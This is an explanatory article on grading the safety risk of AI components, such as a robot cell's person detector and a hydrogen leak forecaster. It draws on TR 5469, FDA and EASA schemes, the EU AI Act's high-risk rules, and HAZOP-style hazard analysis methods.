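Suppose that ten leaks would reach 4% if nobody acted. Operators who see only the sensor readings ventilate in time in eight cases, and the shutdown has to deal with the other two. If low forecasts lead the operators to wait, and they ventilate in time in only five cases, the shutdown has to act five times instead of twice. If it fails once in 1,000 demands, its failures become 2.5 times as frequent, even though it is as reliable as before.

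Whether this is acceptable depends on how the designers graded the shutdown. If they assumed that all ten leaks would reach it, the risk stays within the range they accepted. If they relied on the operators to prevent eight leaks, bad advice can raise the risk above the target.

TR 5469 allows either grade, because it places aids for human supervisors at level C or D. It also warns that a person in the loop can add risk. In its example, a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road can't understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

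Level C seems the better fit for the hydrogen system unless its designers can show that the shutdown is adequate without help from the operators. This higher grade would rule out letting the AI learn in use. Flehmig and colleagues consider such learning helpful in complex environments, although their design doesn't include it. The developers would also have to show that the AI was not in class III.

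### Influence and consequence in medicine

Medical regulators have a more direct way to grade advice. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) introduced it in its 2018 standard V&V 40, which covers computer models that support decisions about medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted it for AI in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*.

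In both documents, model risk combines two factors. Model influence is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence for a decision. Decision consequence is how serious the results of a wrong decision would be. Developers start with the question the model will help answer and its exact role in answering it. They then assess the model risk, which determines how much evidence they need that the model is credible in that role.

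Suppose a drug trial uses a model to predict which participants will have a life-threatening reaction, and its predictions alone determine who can go home after taking the drug and who must stay in hospital. The model's influence is high, and so is the consequence of an error, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from help. The FDA's draft rates the risk in a similar example as high.

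A second trial uses the same model with the same error rate, but a doctor also examines each participant and looks at blood tests before deciding. Sending the wrong person home would be just as dangerous. However, the model has less influence on the decision, so its developers would need less evidence. If the hospital used the predictions only to plan how many beds it needed, the consequences of an error would be less serious too.

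The weak point of this method is that influence depends on what people do as well as on the written procedure. If busy doctors send home nearly everyone with a low predicted risk, the model has almost as much influence in the second trial as in the first. Developers could test this by showing doctors the same files with different predictions. If changing the prediction reversed 40 of 100 decisions, it would be hard to call the model's influence low.

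The same test would suit the hydrogen system. The sensors show operators only the current concentration, so the AI provides their only forecast and could strongly influence when they act. The developers could run simulated leaks in which the forecast is too low and measure how much longer operators wait before they ventilate. The results would be better evidence of the system's effect on safety than the fact that it sits outside the shutdown circuit.

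### Human authority in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how much authority people keep:

- Level 1 is assistance. The AI provides information or helps someone choose, but the person makes the decision.
- Level 2 is teamwork. The AI can make some decisions and carry them out, while a person directs it or shares the task with it.
- Level 3 is advanced automation. The AI decides and acts with little or no human oversight.

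EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07, published for consultation in November 2025, covers levels 1 and 2. The level affects what designers must do for the people involved. Pilots who receive advice need to understand it well enough to reject it, while pilots who share control with an AI also need to know who is doing what.

The severity of a failure is separate from the AI's level of authority. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists aviation's five severity categories, from catastrophic to no effect, and the corresponding assurance levels, from A for the strictest to E. A level 1 system that shows pilots the wrong runway could contribute to a catastrophe, whereas a level 3 system that controls the cabin lights might have no effect on safety. If a single scale combined authority and severity, designers could get a milder grade by adding a pilot to approve the AI's decisions, even if the pilot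 had no time to check them.

Even with separate scales, assessors have to test whether people can use the authority they have. The pilots in the two 737 MAX crashes had the authority to counteract MCAS, but they did not respond as Boeing had assumed in its severity rating.

### Where the schemes disagree

EASA's levels apply only to aviation and the FDA's draft only to drugs, but using them on other components shows how much the grades depend on what a scheme measures.

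| | Person detector | Optimiser with speed and position limits | Hydrogen forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity level | PL d | None | None |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | Permanent injury | Lost production, more entries | Avoidable shutdown, rarely an uncontrolled leak |
| Influence on the decision | Sole basis | Sole basis | One source among several |
| Human authority (EASA) | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 1 |
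| Usage level | A1 | C | D according to Flehmig and colleagues, arguably C |
| Technology class | II at best | II at best | II at best |

The schemes agree fairly well on the person detector but not on the optimiser. Nobody approves the optimiser's paths, so it has as much autonomy as the detector, but it needs no integrity level because the limits prevent a dangerous movement. Its technology class matters at usage level C, though, and if its developers can't find suitable methods to verify it, it falls into class III and has no accepted route under TR 5469, even though the direct consequences of its mistakes are mild.

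The designers can resolve this as with the hydrogen shutdown, by making the safety function strong enough for the worst conditions the AI can create. If the optimiser could cause four entries an hour, the stop function would need PL e, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. A detector working alone could then miss only one entry in 40 million, a limit 20 times stricter than before.

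Limiting the number of entries would be cheaper. After a third entry, a conventional counter could hold the arm still for the rest of the hour. With one-minute visits, people would be in danger for at most a twentieth of the time, so PL d would still be enough, and the detector could be allowed to miss one entry in 3 million. The counter would have to be as reliable as the stop function requires, but the designers could achieve that with existing standards. The optimiser could then no longer raise the demand rate above the planned value, which would give the designers a good case for moving the optimiser to level D.

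## When does European law treat an AI component as high-risk?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies across industries and, unlike TR 5469, is legally binding. It does not grade components on a scale, but classes an AI system as either high-risk or not. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market, has duties such as risk management, control of training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* summarises these duties.

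A system can become high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already fall under European safety law, such as machines and medical devices. Article 6(2) covers a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the rules for AI in products and postponed the duties for both groups.

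### The test for products

Under Article 6(1), two conditions must both hold:

- The AI system is meant to be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I of the Act, or is itself such a product.
- That law requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that the product meets the legal requirements.

Annex I lists laws that cover machinery, toys, lifts, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft, among other products. Software can itself be a product, as some is under the Machinery Regulation.

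Some laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, which are European standards that count as a way of meeting the law. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat such products as still meeting the condition about outside assessment, so a manufacturer can't avoid the high-risk class by choosing self-assessment.

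Suppose a toy contains an AI safety component, and toy law lets the manufacturer do its own assessment instead of using an outside body. The AI is high-risk, but under the amended AI Act the manufacturer can still do its own assessment if it also follows harmonised standards or official specifications that cover the Act's requirements.

Under the new Article 6(1c), a product doesn't meet the condition if it needs an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety. A smart thermostat, for example, might need one only because its radio could disturb other devices.

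### Purpose and consequence

Article 3(14) defines a safety component as a component that either fulfils a safety function or endangers the health and safety of people or property if it fails or malfunctions.

The July amendment added that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. The European Commission had used almost the same words in its draft two months earlier. One of the Commission's examples, a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and stops or slows the robot to prevent injury, is practically the same as the person detector.

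The Commission's list of safety functions also includes watching for dangerous situations, detecting worn parts that could cause harm, and supervising another safety system. The model that looks for dirt on the detector's cameras would probably qualify as a safety component, although it only alerts a technician. The hydrogen forecast might also qualify because it warns operators of danger, even though Flehmig and colleagues place it at the lowest usage level, D.

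Providers have considerable influence over this part of the definition because they state the intended purpose in their instructions, advertising and technical documents. But buyers can change the purpose. Suppose a company sells a camera system for counting visitors in a lobby, and a lift manufacturer uses it to stop the doors from closing on people. According to the European Commission, someone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, here the lift manufacturer, can take on the provider's duties.

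Providers have less influence over the other part of the definition, because it depends on what happens when the system goes wrong. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that times a lift's doors and detects obstacles. The provider may have designed it to keep the lift running efficiently, but a malfunction could injure a passenger. Similarly, a provider may intend lane assistance to make driving more pleasant, but the car could crash if it steered unexpectedly.

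### What counts as a malfunction

The Commission's draft interprets "failure or malfunctioning" broadly. It includes:

- wrong outputs, such as false negatives and false positives;
- loss of the function;
- unstable performance or drift, meaning that performance changes over time;
- outputs that arrive too late;
- misclassifications that lead to dangerous control decisions.

The draft's concept of a malfunction is much broader than that of a fault in IEC 61508. Under the draft, a missed person is a false negative, so it counts as a malfunction even if nothing is broken and the detector stays within its permitted miss rate.

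A malfunction matters for the classification only if it endangers people or property. It might put the product in an unsafe state, keep it there, or prevent a protective response. Inconvenience, purely financial loss and damage to a company's reputation don't count. The danger also has to be more than theoretical, but the draft sets no minimum probability. Two assessors could therefore agree on how a component fails and still classify it differently.

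Two AI systems with the same purpose can be classified differently because of what they control. The European Commission compares two that save energy at home. One makes a gas appliance burn its fuel more efficiently. It is a safety component if the appliance's design allows an AI failure to produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. The other adjusts heating times to the household's habits. It is not a safety component, because its worst mistakes lead to a cold room or a higher bill.

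The appliance's design also matters. If a conventional device reliably shut off the gas before carbon monoxide could build up, the provider could argue that an AI failure would no longer endanger anyone. Similarly, the speed limiter keeps the optimiser from needing an integrity level.

### What the amendment changed

The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), this exclusion does not apply to systems whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The gas optimiser therefore remains a safety component if it could cause carbon monoxide to form, even though it serves efficiency.

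The two provisions leave a gap for damage to property. For example, an AI system might save energy by adjusting a lift's motor, and a failure could ruin the motor while conventional brakes kept the passengers safe. The system could be a safety component under Article 3(14), which still mentions property. Article 6(1a) seems to exclude it as performance optimisation, and Article 6(1b) doesn't clearly reverse that exclusion, because it mentions health and safety but not property.

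The recitals, which explain a law's purpose, support the opposite reading. They describe safety components as systems that could harm "the health and safety of persons or property". A court could therefore decide that ruining a motor is a safety matter, in which case the "non-safety" exclusion wouldn't apply.

The Commission's guidelines don't settle this, because the draft, published on 19 May 2026, predates the amendment. The consultation on the draft was due to close on 23 July, according to Mondaq, one day before the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), a legal commentary written after the amendment took effect, still refers to the guidelines as a draft. The Commission notes that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

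### The robot cell under Article 6(1)

The first step is to find out which of the cell's components are safety components.

| Component | Intended purpose | Possible result of a failure | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person detector | Preventing injury | The arm hits someone | Yes, by purpose and consequence |
| Optimiser without separate limits | Faster production | The arm moves too fast to stop in time | Yes, by consequence |
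| Optimiser with speed and position limits and an entry counter | Faster production | Lost production | No |
| Sorting camera on its own computer | Quality control | A bad shelf part passes as good | No |
| Sorting camera on the detector's computer | Quality control | The stop signal arrives late | Yes, by consequence |

An optimiser with speed and position limits but no entry counter is harder to classify. Its paths could still make people enter more often, but it may be saving time, as its developers trained it to do. If "malfunction" means failing at the intended task, the definition doesn't cover this case.

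One of the European Commission's examples suggests a broader reading. In it, an AI system chooses where a farm machine sprays chemicals, to use them efficiently. The Commission counts the system as a possible safety component because it might not take account of people nearby. It could spray someone even when it chooses the right part of the field. By analogy, an optimiser that doesn't take account of how often people have to enter the cell could also qualify.

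If the sorting camera inspects brake parts, it could pass a cracked one that injures a driver months later, but the camera is part of the robot cell, not the car. Article 3(14) doesn't limit the danger to people near the product, so it could cover the driver. However, the Commission judges failures by their effect on "the safety of the product", which would suggest looking only at the cell. The text supports either reading, so a provider of such a camera would be unwise to assume that the quality-control exclusion applies.

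A safety component is high-risk only if its product also requires outside assessment. For machines, the European Commission refers to the categories listed in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. The person detector is high-risk if the cell or its safety components are on that list. Otherwise, it is not high-risk, even though missing a person can cause permanent injury.

### Why machinery is now a special case

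Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to products in Section A, such as toys and medical devices. For products in Section B, which include cars, trains and aircraft, legislators build AI requirements into each sector's law, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains. The July amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

The person detector can therefore still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but most of its developers' duties will come from machinery law. These duties don't exist yet. The European Union requires the Commission to add them to the Machinery Regulation and to ensure protection consistent with the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission missed that date, the detector would still be classified as high-risk, but it would be subject only to the ordinary rules for machines.

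The move also creates a drafting problem. Article 2(2) of the AI Act lists the provisions that apply to Section B products, including Article 6(1) but not the new Articles 6(1a) to 6(1c). The new articles probably apply anyway, because they explain terms used in Article 6(1). If they didn't, the case for excluding an optimiser that could only damage property from the high-risk category would be weaker in a robot cell than in a lift, because lifts remain in Section A.

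### The list of sensitive uses

Under Article 6(2) of the Act, a system can be high-risk because of its use, even if it isn't part of a regulated product. Annex III lists these uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Most of these areas concern people's rights more than their physical safety. Critical infrastructure is closer to functional safety because it covers safety components in areas such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity.

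The robot cell could come under Annex III if the factory used it to judge workers. For example, a separate AI program might analyse the detector's recordings and rate how quickly each technician clears a blockage. Legal 500 includes tools that monitor or evaluate employees among the typical high-risk uses. The program would probably be high-risk because its ratings could affect someone's job, even though it can't injure anyone.

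Article 6(3) lets providers exempt a system on this list if it does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares for an assessment.

The European Commission interprets these exemptions narrowly. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for is a procedural task, but ranking the applicants is not. Showing an official the relevant law can count as preparation, but recommending a decision in a particular case can't. Having a person approve the result isn't enough for an exemption.

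These rules have the same aim as "model influence" in medicine, but the Commission looks at the type of task and doesn't require providers to measure how often a recommendation changes people's minds. This makes it easier to classify a system before it is in use, although the rules could miss a supposedly minor tool that people follow without question.

A system that profiles people can't be exempted. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's work performance, health or behaviour. The program that rates technicians does this, so its provider couldn't claim an exemption on the ground that it only prepares for a manager's assessment. The exemptions also don't apply to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), so the person detector's provider couldn't use them either.

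### Components that work together

The European Commission treats separate modules as a single system if their combined purpose or output materially influences a decision about an individual. Otherwise, a provider might avoid the high-risk class by dividing a system into parts that seem harmless on their own. In a hiring system, for example, one module could extract facts from applications, another could score the applications, and a third could rank the applicants. A module that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption as part of such a system, unless it is separable and doesn't feed into the decision.

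This passage is in the part of the draft on Annex III and concerns decisions about individuals, whereas Article 6(1) is about components. Gowling WLG, a law firm, takes the passage to mean that complex systems are "assessed as a whole, not component-by-component", which is too broad for the robot cell. A sorting camera doesn't become high-risk just because it works beside a person detector.

A provider could also split the detector itself into a network that estimates where people are and a separate program that decides whether to stop the arm. The network would still be a safety component by consequence if a wrong position could keep the arm moving towards someone, even if the provider described it as a general position estimator with no safety function.

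### When the duties begin

The duties for uses listed in Annex III begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of standards and of national authorities to supervise the rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

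Systems already on the market before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to each type and model, so a manufacturer that sold one unit in time can keep selling identical ones. It is unclear what counts as identical for a trained model. Retraining a network on new pictures leaves its architecture unchanged but can alter which people it fails to detect.

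### One legal class and several engineering levels

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk: unacceptable (banned), high, limited, and minimal or none. The high-risk level is not divided further, so, like usage level A1, it can include both a detector that prevents bruises and one that prevents deaths.

Components that pose the same danger can also fall into different classes. If two machines could cause the same injury, but only one belongs to a category that requires outside assessment, only that machine's detector is high-risk. The class therefore depends partly on how legislators regulated the product before it contained AI.

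Unlike an integrity level, a legal class determines whether certain legal duties apply, which companies need to know before they invest in a product. A detector in the cell that was classed as high-risk would still need PL d, and compliance with the AI Act wouldn't show that it was reliable enough for that level.

Because a system is either high-risk or not, it matters a great deal where the boundary lies, and this is the main argument for defining safety components more narrowly. The European Union argues that the old definition was too unclear for providers to apply and could have made systems high-risk without good reason. A cautious manufacturer might have treated every AI feature in a regulated product as a safety component, even one that recommends music in a toy. For machinery, the EU also wanted to avoid overlapping rules. These concerns are reasonable, since documenting a music recommender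 takes time that could be used to test a person detector.

The new exclusion, however, covers only "non-safety" aspects of optimisation or convenience, so a provider has to know that a function is unrelated to safety before relying on it. Article 6(1b) then requires the same judgement about consequences as the old definition. Apart from the possible gap for property, the amendment seems to change mainly how the law explains the boundary.

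The new Article 6(1a) also leaves the initial judgement to the provider, who benefits if the component is not classified as high-risk. A provider that claims an exemption under Article 6(3) has to document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. Article 6(1a) contains no such duty, so an authority might learn of a wrong classification only after an accident.

An honest provider can also get the answer wrong by overlooking a way the system could fail. The European Commission names the system's architecture and its "failure modes and effects" as key evidence of whether a failure would endanger anyone. Before concluding that the optimiser only affects production, the provider therefore needs to work out what would happen if it chose a path that was too fast, too close to the entrance or too late to be useful.

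## How do guide words produce a list of possible deviations?

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a systematic way to find possible deviations. A team goes through a design part by part and combines the properties of each part with guide words such as "no", "more" or "late".

The method comes from the chemical industry. According to *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026), it originated in the 1960s at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) credits it to Lawley's 1974 work. The international standard IEC 61882 now describes it.

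### How a HAZOP works

The team includes people who know how the plant was designed and how it is operated and maintained. They divide the plant into parts, or nodes, and take the following steps for each one:

1. State the intention, which is what the node should do.
2. Choose the attributes that matter, such as flow or temperature.
3. Combine each attribute with each guide word to suggest a deviation.
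4. Record the deviation's possible causes, its consequences and any existing safeguards, and recommend changes if the safeguards aren't enough.

Suppose a pipe is meant to carry cold water to a reactor. "No" and "flow" suggest that no water arrives, perhaps because a pump has stopped, and the reactor overheats. "Reverse" and "flow" suggest that liquid from the reactor runs back into the pipe. "Reverse" and "temperature" make no sense together, so the team skips that pair.

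*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) lists eleven guide words adapted from IEC 61882. "No", "more", "less" and "reverse" have their ordinary meanings. "As well as" means that something extra happens, "part of" that only some of the intention is achieved, and "other than" that something quite different happens. "Early" and "late" refer to clock time, while "before" and "after" refer to the order of events. The words are meant to stimulate ideas, so it doesn't matter which one leads the team to a given hazard.

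### From pipes to signals

Software passes on information that can be missing, late or wrong, though it has no flow or temperature. Engineers began adapting HAZOP to computers in the early 1990s. One version, CHAZOP, dates from guidance that Britain's Health and Safety Executive published in 1991 for computer-controlled plants.

Another version, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), uses only five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. "Commission" means something happens when it shouldn't, and "value" means the information is wrong. Analysts follow the information from the sensors through the software to the motors or displays, and apply the five words at each step.

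*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) adapts SHARD to a prototype two-armed robot that supports patients who can't hold the position needed for a breast X-ray. Staff can't support them during the X-ray because of the radiation. The researchers applied the guide words to the robot's actions as well as its messages, so "value" could also mean that an arm pressed too hard.

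Many of the most serious deviations the researchers found were actions that came too soon. For example, the arms could move before the system had checked the patient's posture, or someone could trigger the X-ray before the patient was still. They added requirements for a pause after each change of posture and a new check after each interruption. These results are useful for an early design, but the analysis can't show how often such deviations would occur with real patients.

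Stefanakos and colleagues also found that "early" and "late" added nothing for purely logical decisions, because a badly timed decision amounted to a missing or wrong one. The two words would add something for the person detector, because the arm in the cell keeps moving while the detector decides, whereas the mammography robot is designed to wait until a check succeeds.

### The person detector's table

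Suppose the detector also counts the people in the cell and estimates where they are, so that the arm can restart when everyone has left. Its intention could then be written as "Detect everyone who enters, determine how many people are inside and where they are, and stop the arm before it can reach any of them."

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
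| No | Does not detect a technician | A tall pallet hides the technician | The arm keeps moving and can hit them | Hold the arm still while a pallet passes |
| Late | Sends the stop signal 0.3 seconds late | Other software slows down the computer | The arm reaches the technician before it stops | Run the detector on its own computer |
| More | Counts two people when there is one | A polished panel reflects the technician | The arm stays still after the technician leaves | Cover the panel |
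| Less | Counts one person when there are two | One technician walks close behind another | When one leaves, the arm restarts with the other inside | Restart only by a button outside, after a visual check |
| Other than (position) | Places a technician 0.3 metres too far out | Someone has knocked a camera | The stop signal comes too late | Check the cameras against marks on the floor |
| Part of | Detects a technician's body but not an outstretched arm | A trolley hides the arm | The robot stops too close to the technician's hand | Add an arm's length to every detected outline |
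| Other than (identity) | Takes a crouching technician for a trolley | No training image shows anyone crouching | The arm keeps moving and can hit them | Stop for any unexpected object |

The row for "less" shows why the whole list is worth going through. The detector correctly stops the arm when the two technicians enter, so a test that checked only the response to entries would miss the danger, which arises when one of them leaves.

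Different deviations can also have the same effect. Suppose the technician and the arm are moving towards each other, each at 1.5 metres per second. If the detector places the technician 0.3 metres too far out, it registers the entry 0.2 seconds late. In that time, the two move 0.6 metres closer together, which uses up the cell's entire margin. A team that set a strict limit for delays but none for position errors would miss this problem.

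A deviation that only stops production can have indirect effects too. If the arm often stops for no visible reason, technicians may enter more often to look for the fault, or someone may switch the detector off.

The table depends on how the team words the intention. Qi and colleagues note that HAZOP assumes problems arise only from deviations from the intended design. If the team copied the intention from a specification that mentioned only upright people, the crouching technician might never appear in the table. It is therefore safer to state the result the component must achieve, such as stopping the arm before it reaches anyone, than to copy the specification.

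### How the combinations multiply

The table covers one component, but the stop function has at least five nodes: the cameras, the network, the stop logic, the connection to the robot and the brakes. If each has four attributes and the team uses all eleven guide words, there are

5 × 4 × 11 = 220 combinations

At five minutes each, these would take more than 18 hours. Repeating the analysis for three kinds of lighting and four postures would produce 2,640 combinations and take 220 hours. Treating lighting and posture as possible causes of a deviation, as in the table, is more practical.

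The team also can't examine every pair of deviations, since 220 combinations form 24,090 pairs. HAZOP tables therefore usually list one deviation at a time, and can miss two that are dangerous only together. Fault trees deal with such pairs more directly.

Guiochet reports how many deviations analysts considered in three real projects. The analysts applied guide words to diagrams of how people and robots interact, including the conditions that should hold and the messages that should pass between them. One project, MIRAS, developed a robot that helps patients stand up and walk. Standing up had nine conditions, and applying six guide words to each gave 54 possible deviations. For example, applying "no" to the condition that the robot is in front of the patient gives a possible case where the patient tries to stand up while the robot is in the wrong place, and falls.

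The table adds up Guiochet's figures for conditions and messages. A deviation counts as "interpreted" if the analyst found a meaning for it.

| Project | Deviations considered | Interpreted | Led to a recommendation | Hazards identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHRIENDS (factory robot) | 1,694 | 768 | 394 | 21 |
| MIRAS (walking aid) | 993 | 297 | 157 | 16 |
| SAPHARI (factory robot) | 2,520 | 152 | 86 | 28 |

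The work was manageable because each study took one analyst less than half a month. The lists of hazards are short because many deviations lead to the same harm. In MIRAS, for example, the analyst identified a fall caused by the robot 88 times.

### Does the method find the hazards?

The MIRAS team had also held an ordinary workshop between a safety analyst and robotics experts. The guide words led to every hazard that the workshop had found and to some new ones, including the possibility that the robot could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. This is encouraging, but Guiochet was evaluating his own method, and nobody knows how many hazards both approaches missed. He notes that no single technique can find them all.

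The results may also depend on the analyst. In PHRIENDS, the analyst found a meaning for 45% of the deviations, compared with 6% in SAPHARI, although Guiochet describes the projects as similar in complexity. The robots and diagrams were different, so the analysts' judgement may explain only part of the gap. A fairer test would be to give the same design to several analysts and compare their lists.

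Elhosary and Moselhi (2024) describe conventional HAZOP as slow, expensive and heavily dependent on human judgement. Guiochet's approach reduces the cost because one analyst does most of the work and experts check the results. But fewer people are then present to notice something unexpected during the analysis.

His diagrams also omit conditions such as lighting, a gap that matters for AI. He acknowledges that the same scenario could have different deviations and consequences in bright and dim light. An analyst using the diagrams for the robot cell could overlook the night shift, when the lamps are dimmer.

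### Guide words for training a model

The person detector's table says little about why the network might miss someone. To trace such errors back to their origin, Qi and colleagues developed a version of HAZOP called HILLS, which analyses a system at three levels:

- the system level, which covers the hardware, software and users;
- the machine-learning lifecycle, which includes collecting and labelling data, choosing settings and deploying the model;
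- the inside of the model, divided into layers or groups of layers.

They keep many of the old guide words and add five for the two lower levels:

| New guide word | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Wrong | A setting or data value is wrong |
| Invalid | Data is invalid, perhaps because it conflicts with another component |
| Incomplete | A data value is incomplete |
| Perturbed | An attacker has altered the data |
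| Incapable | Part of the data can't be labelled |

One example is an underwater vehicle that uses cameras and a neural network to find a dock. At the system level, combining the guide word "no" with "action" gives a possible deviation in which the vehicle doesn't react, perhaps because a camera has stopped sending images. The current could then push the vehicle into an unsafe area. One safeguard is to add acoustic guidance, which doesn't depend on the cameras.

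At the lifecycle level, combining "wrong" with "label" produces a possible deviation in which someone labels a training image incorrectly, making the network less accurate. Qi and colleagues call this a "latent hazard" because a wrong label can't damage anything until the vehicle acts on the network's output. Inside the model, a badly chosen setting could make a layer discard useful parts of the image.

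"Perturbed" is the most useful of the new words because the old ones don't prompt a team to think about attackers. In the robot cell, it might lead the team to ask whether someone could tamper with the training images. "Wrong" and "incomplete" add less because "other than" and "part of" already cover much of what they mean.

The analysis inside the model is less convincing. One entry lists wrong outputs as a possible effect of too few layers and recommends more layers, without specifying which outputs would be wrong or whether they would endanger anyone. Qi and colleagues say the analysis can stop at a higher level once the team has found and mitigated all the hazards. That would often be sensible, because a measure such as acoustic guidance can help regardless of which layer caused the error.

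Qi and colleagues also admit that choosing guide words is "quite subjective", and that experts may use different words for the same cause. This is a problem for HILLS because it connects the levels by matching words. For example, "no localisation" at the lifecycle level suggests a link to "no action" at the system level. If one expert had written "wrong localisation", the link would be harder to find. They applied HILLS to the underwater vehicle but didn't compare the results with an ordinary HAZOP, so it is unclear how many hazards the extra levels would add to the list.

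### A checklist for computer vision

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (*CV-HAZOP*, 2015) looked instead to the scene and the camera for the causes of errors. They followed the light from its source through the air or another medium to the objects, then to the camera and the algorithm. They divided this path into seven locations and described them with 52 parameters, such as the brightness of a light source or the transparency of the air. They also added words for space and time, such as "close", "behind" and "periodic", to the usual guide words.

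Applying the 17 guide words to the 52 parameters produced 884 combinations. Some had no meaning and others had several, and the final checklist contained 947 entries. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine computer vision experts spent a year on the checklist. At least three people analysed each location, and the contributors compared their results. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, a later work on the same checklist, gives the total as over 1,000 entries.

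One entry in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* combines "less" with the number of light sources. If there are fewer than expected, the camera receives too little light from parts of the scene. In the robot cell, this entry would prompt the team to consider a broken lamp or the dimmer night shift. Zendel and colleagues call such entries "hazards" because they make the algorithm lose information. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, they would be possible causes of a hazardous event.

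The main use of the checklist is to find out what a set of test images leaves out. Zendel and colleagues tried this with stereo vision, in which an algorithm estimates distances from the images of two cameras. Six experts went through the 947 entries and judged 289 to be relevant. They then looked for them in three widely used datasets:

| Dataset | Image pairs | Relevant entries found | Share of the 289 |
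|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (road scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Even KITTI contained only about a quarter of the relevant difficulties. All three datasets lacked many of the effects caused by multiple light sources, the medium and the sensor. An algorithm could therefore do well on all three without being tested under those effects. Each missing entry describes a test image that developers could add.

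To check whether the entries described real difficulties, the researchers marked the affected areas in the images and ran six stereo vision algorithms. Every algorithm's error rate was higher in the marked areas than in the whole images, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23 depending on the algorithm and dataset. Randomly placed areas of the same size had about the same error rate as the whole images, so the size of the marked areas didn't explain the difference. The results for the KITTI dataset were less reliable because more than half of the correct distances were missing.

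This is stronger evidence than an analyst's opinion that a checklist looks useful. It shows that the entries match real difficulties, but it doesn't show that the checklist is complete, because the evaluators marked only difficulties that were on it.

A list of causes can also show when a second sensor would add little protection. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, 2023) extended the approach to lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Lidar also depends on light, so the conditions that spoil a camera image might affect it too. In the robot cell, a tall pallet that hides a technician from the cameras would also hide the technician from a lidar mounted next to them.

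### More images than words

No checklist can cover every image that a detector might receive. A greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels has 307,200 pixels, each with 256 possible shades. Zendel and colleagues calculate that there are about 10^739,811 such images.

Most of these images would look like noise, but describing the useful ones in words doesn't solve the problem. "A technician crouching behind a trolley" fits countless images, and the detector might be right about one and wrong about another that looks almost the same. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) discuss this problem, known as "adversarial examples", in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. Developers can't tell from a row in a HAZOP table which of the matching images will cause an error.

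However, the team doesn't need a separate row for every image. The detector reports who is in the cell, where they are and when they entered, and this output can be wrong in only a limited number of ways. "No detection" covers every image in which the network misses someone, including those nobody has thought of. The team can work out what the arm would do next and add a second protection without knowing why the network made the mistake.

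Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this idea with a simulated self-driving car that had to cross a street with five other vehicles. They took the correct positions of these vehicles from the simulator and altered them before they reached the car's control program. They introduced six kinds of error:

- missing a vehicle;
- detecting a vehicle that wasn't there;
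- failing to observe part of the scene;
- misjudging the vehicles' distance;
- misjudging their direction;
- receiving the information late.

The researchers ran 9,661 simulations with errors and 8,695 without. Five of the six kinds of error significantly increased the odds of a collision. The sixth, errors in distance, reduced the gap between vehicles but didn't significantly increase those odds. Because the experiment used no real detector, the results concern how the car's control program responds to each kind of error, whatever caused it. All the simulations used a single traffic situation, so the same errors could have different effects in others.

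People filling in HAZOP tables should be aware that false alarms can be dangerous. In one result, detecting a vehicle that wasn't there made collisions more likely. A car that reacts to a nonexistent vehicle can end up in the path of a real one. In the robot cell, by contrast, a false alarm makes the arm stand still, which is usually safe.

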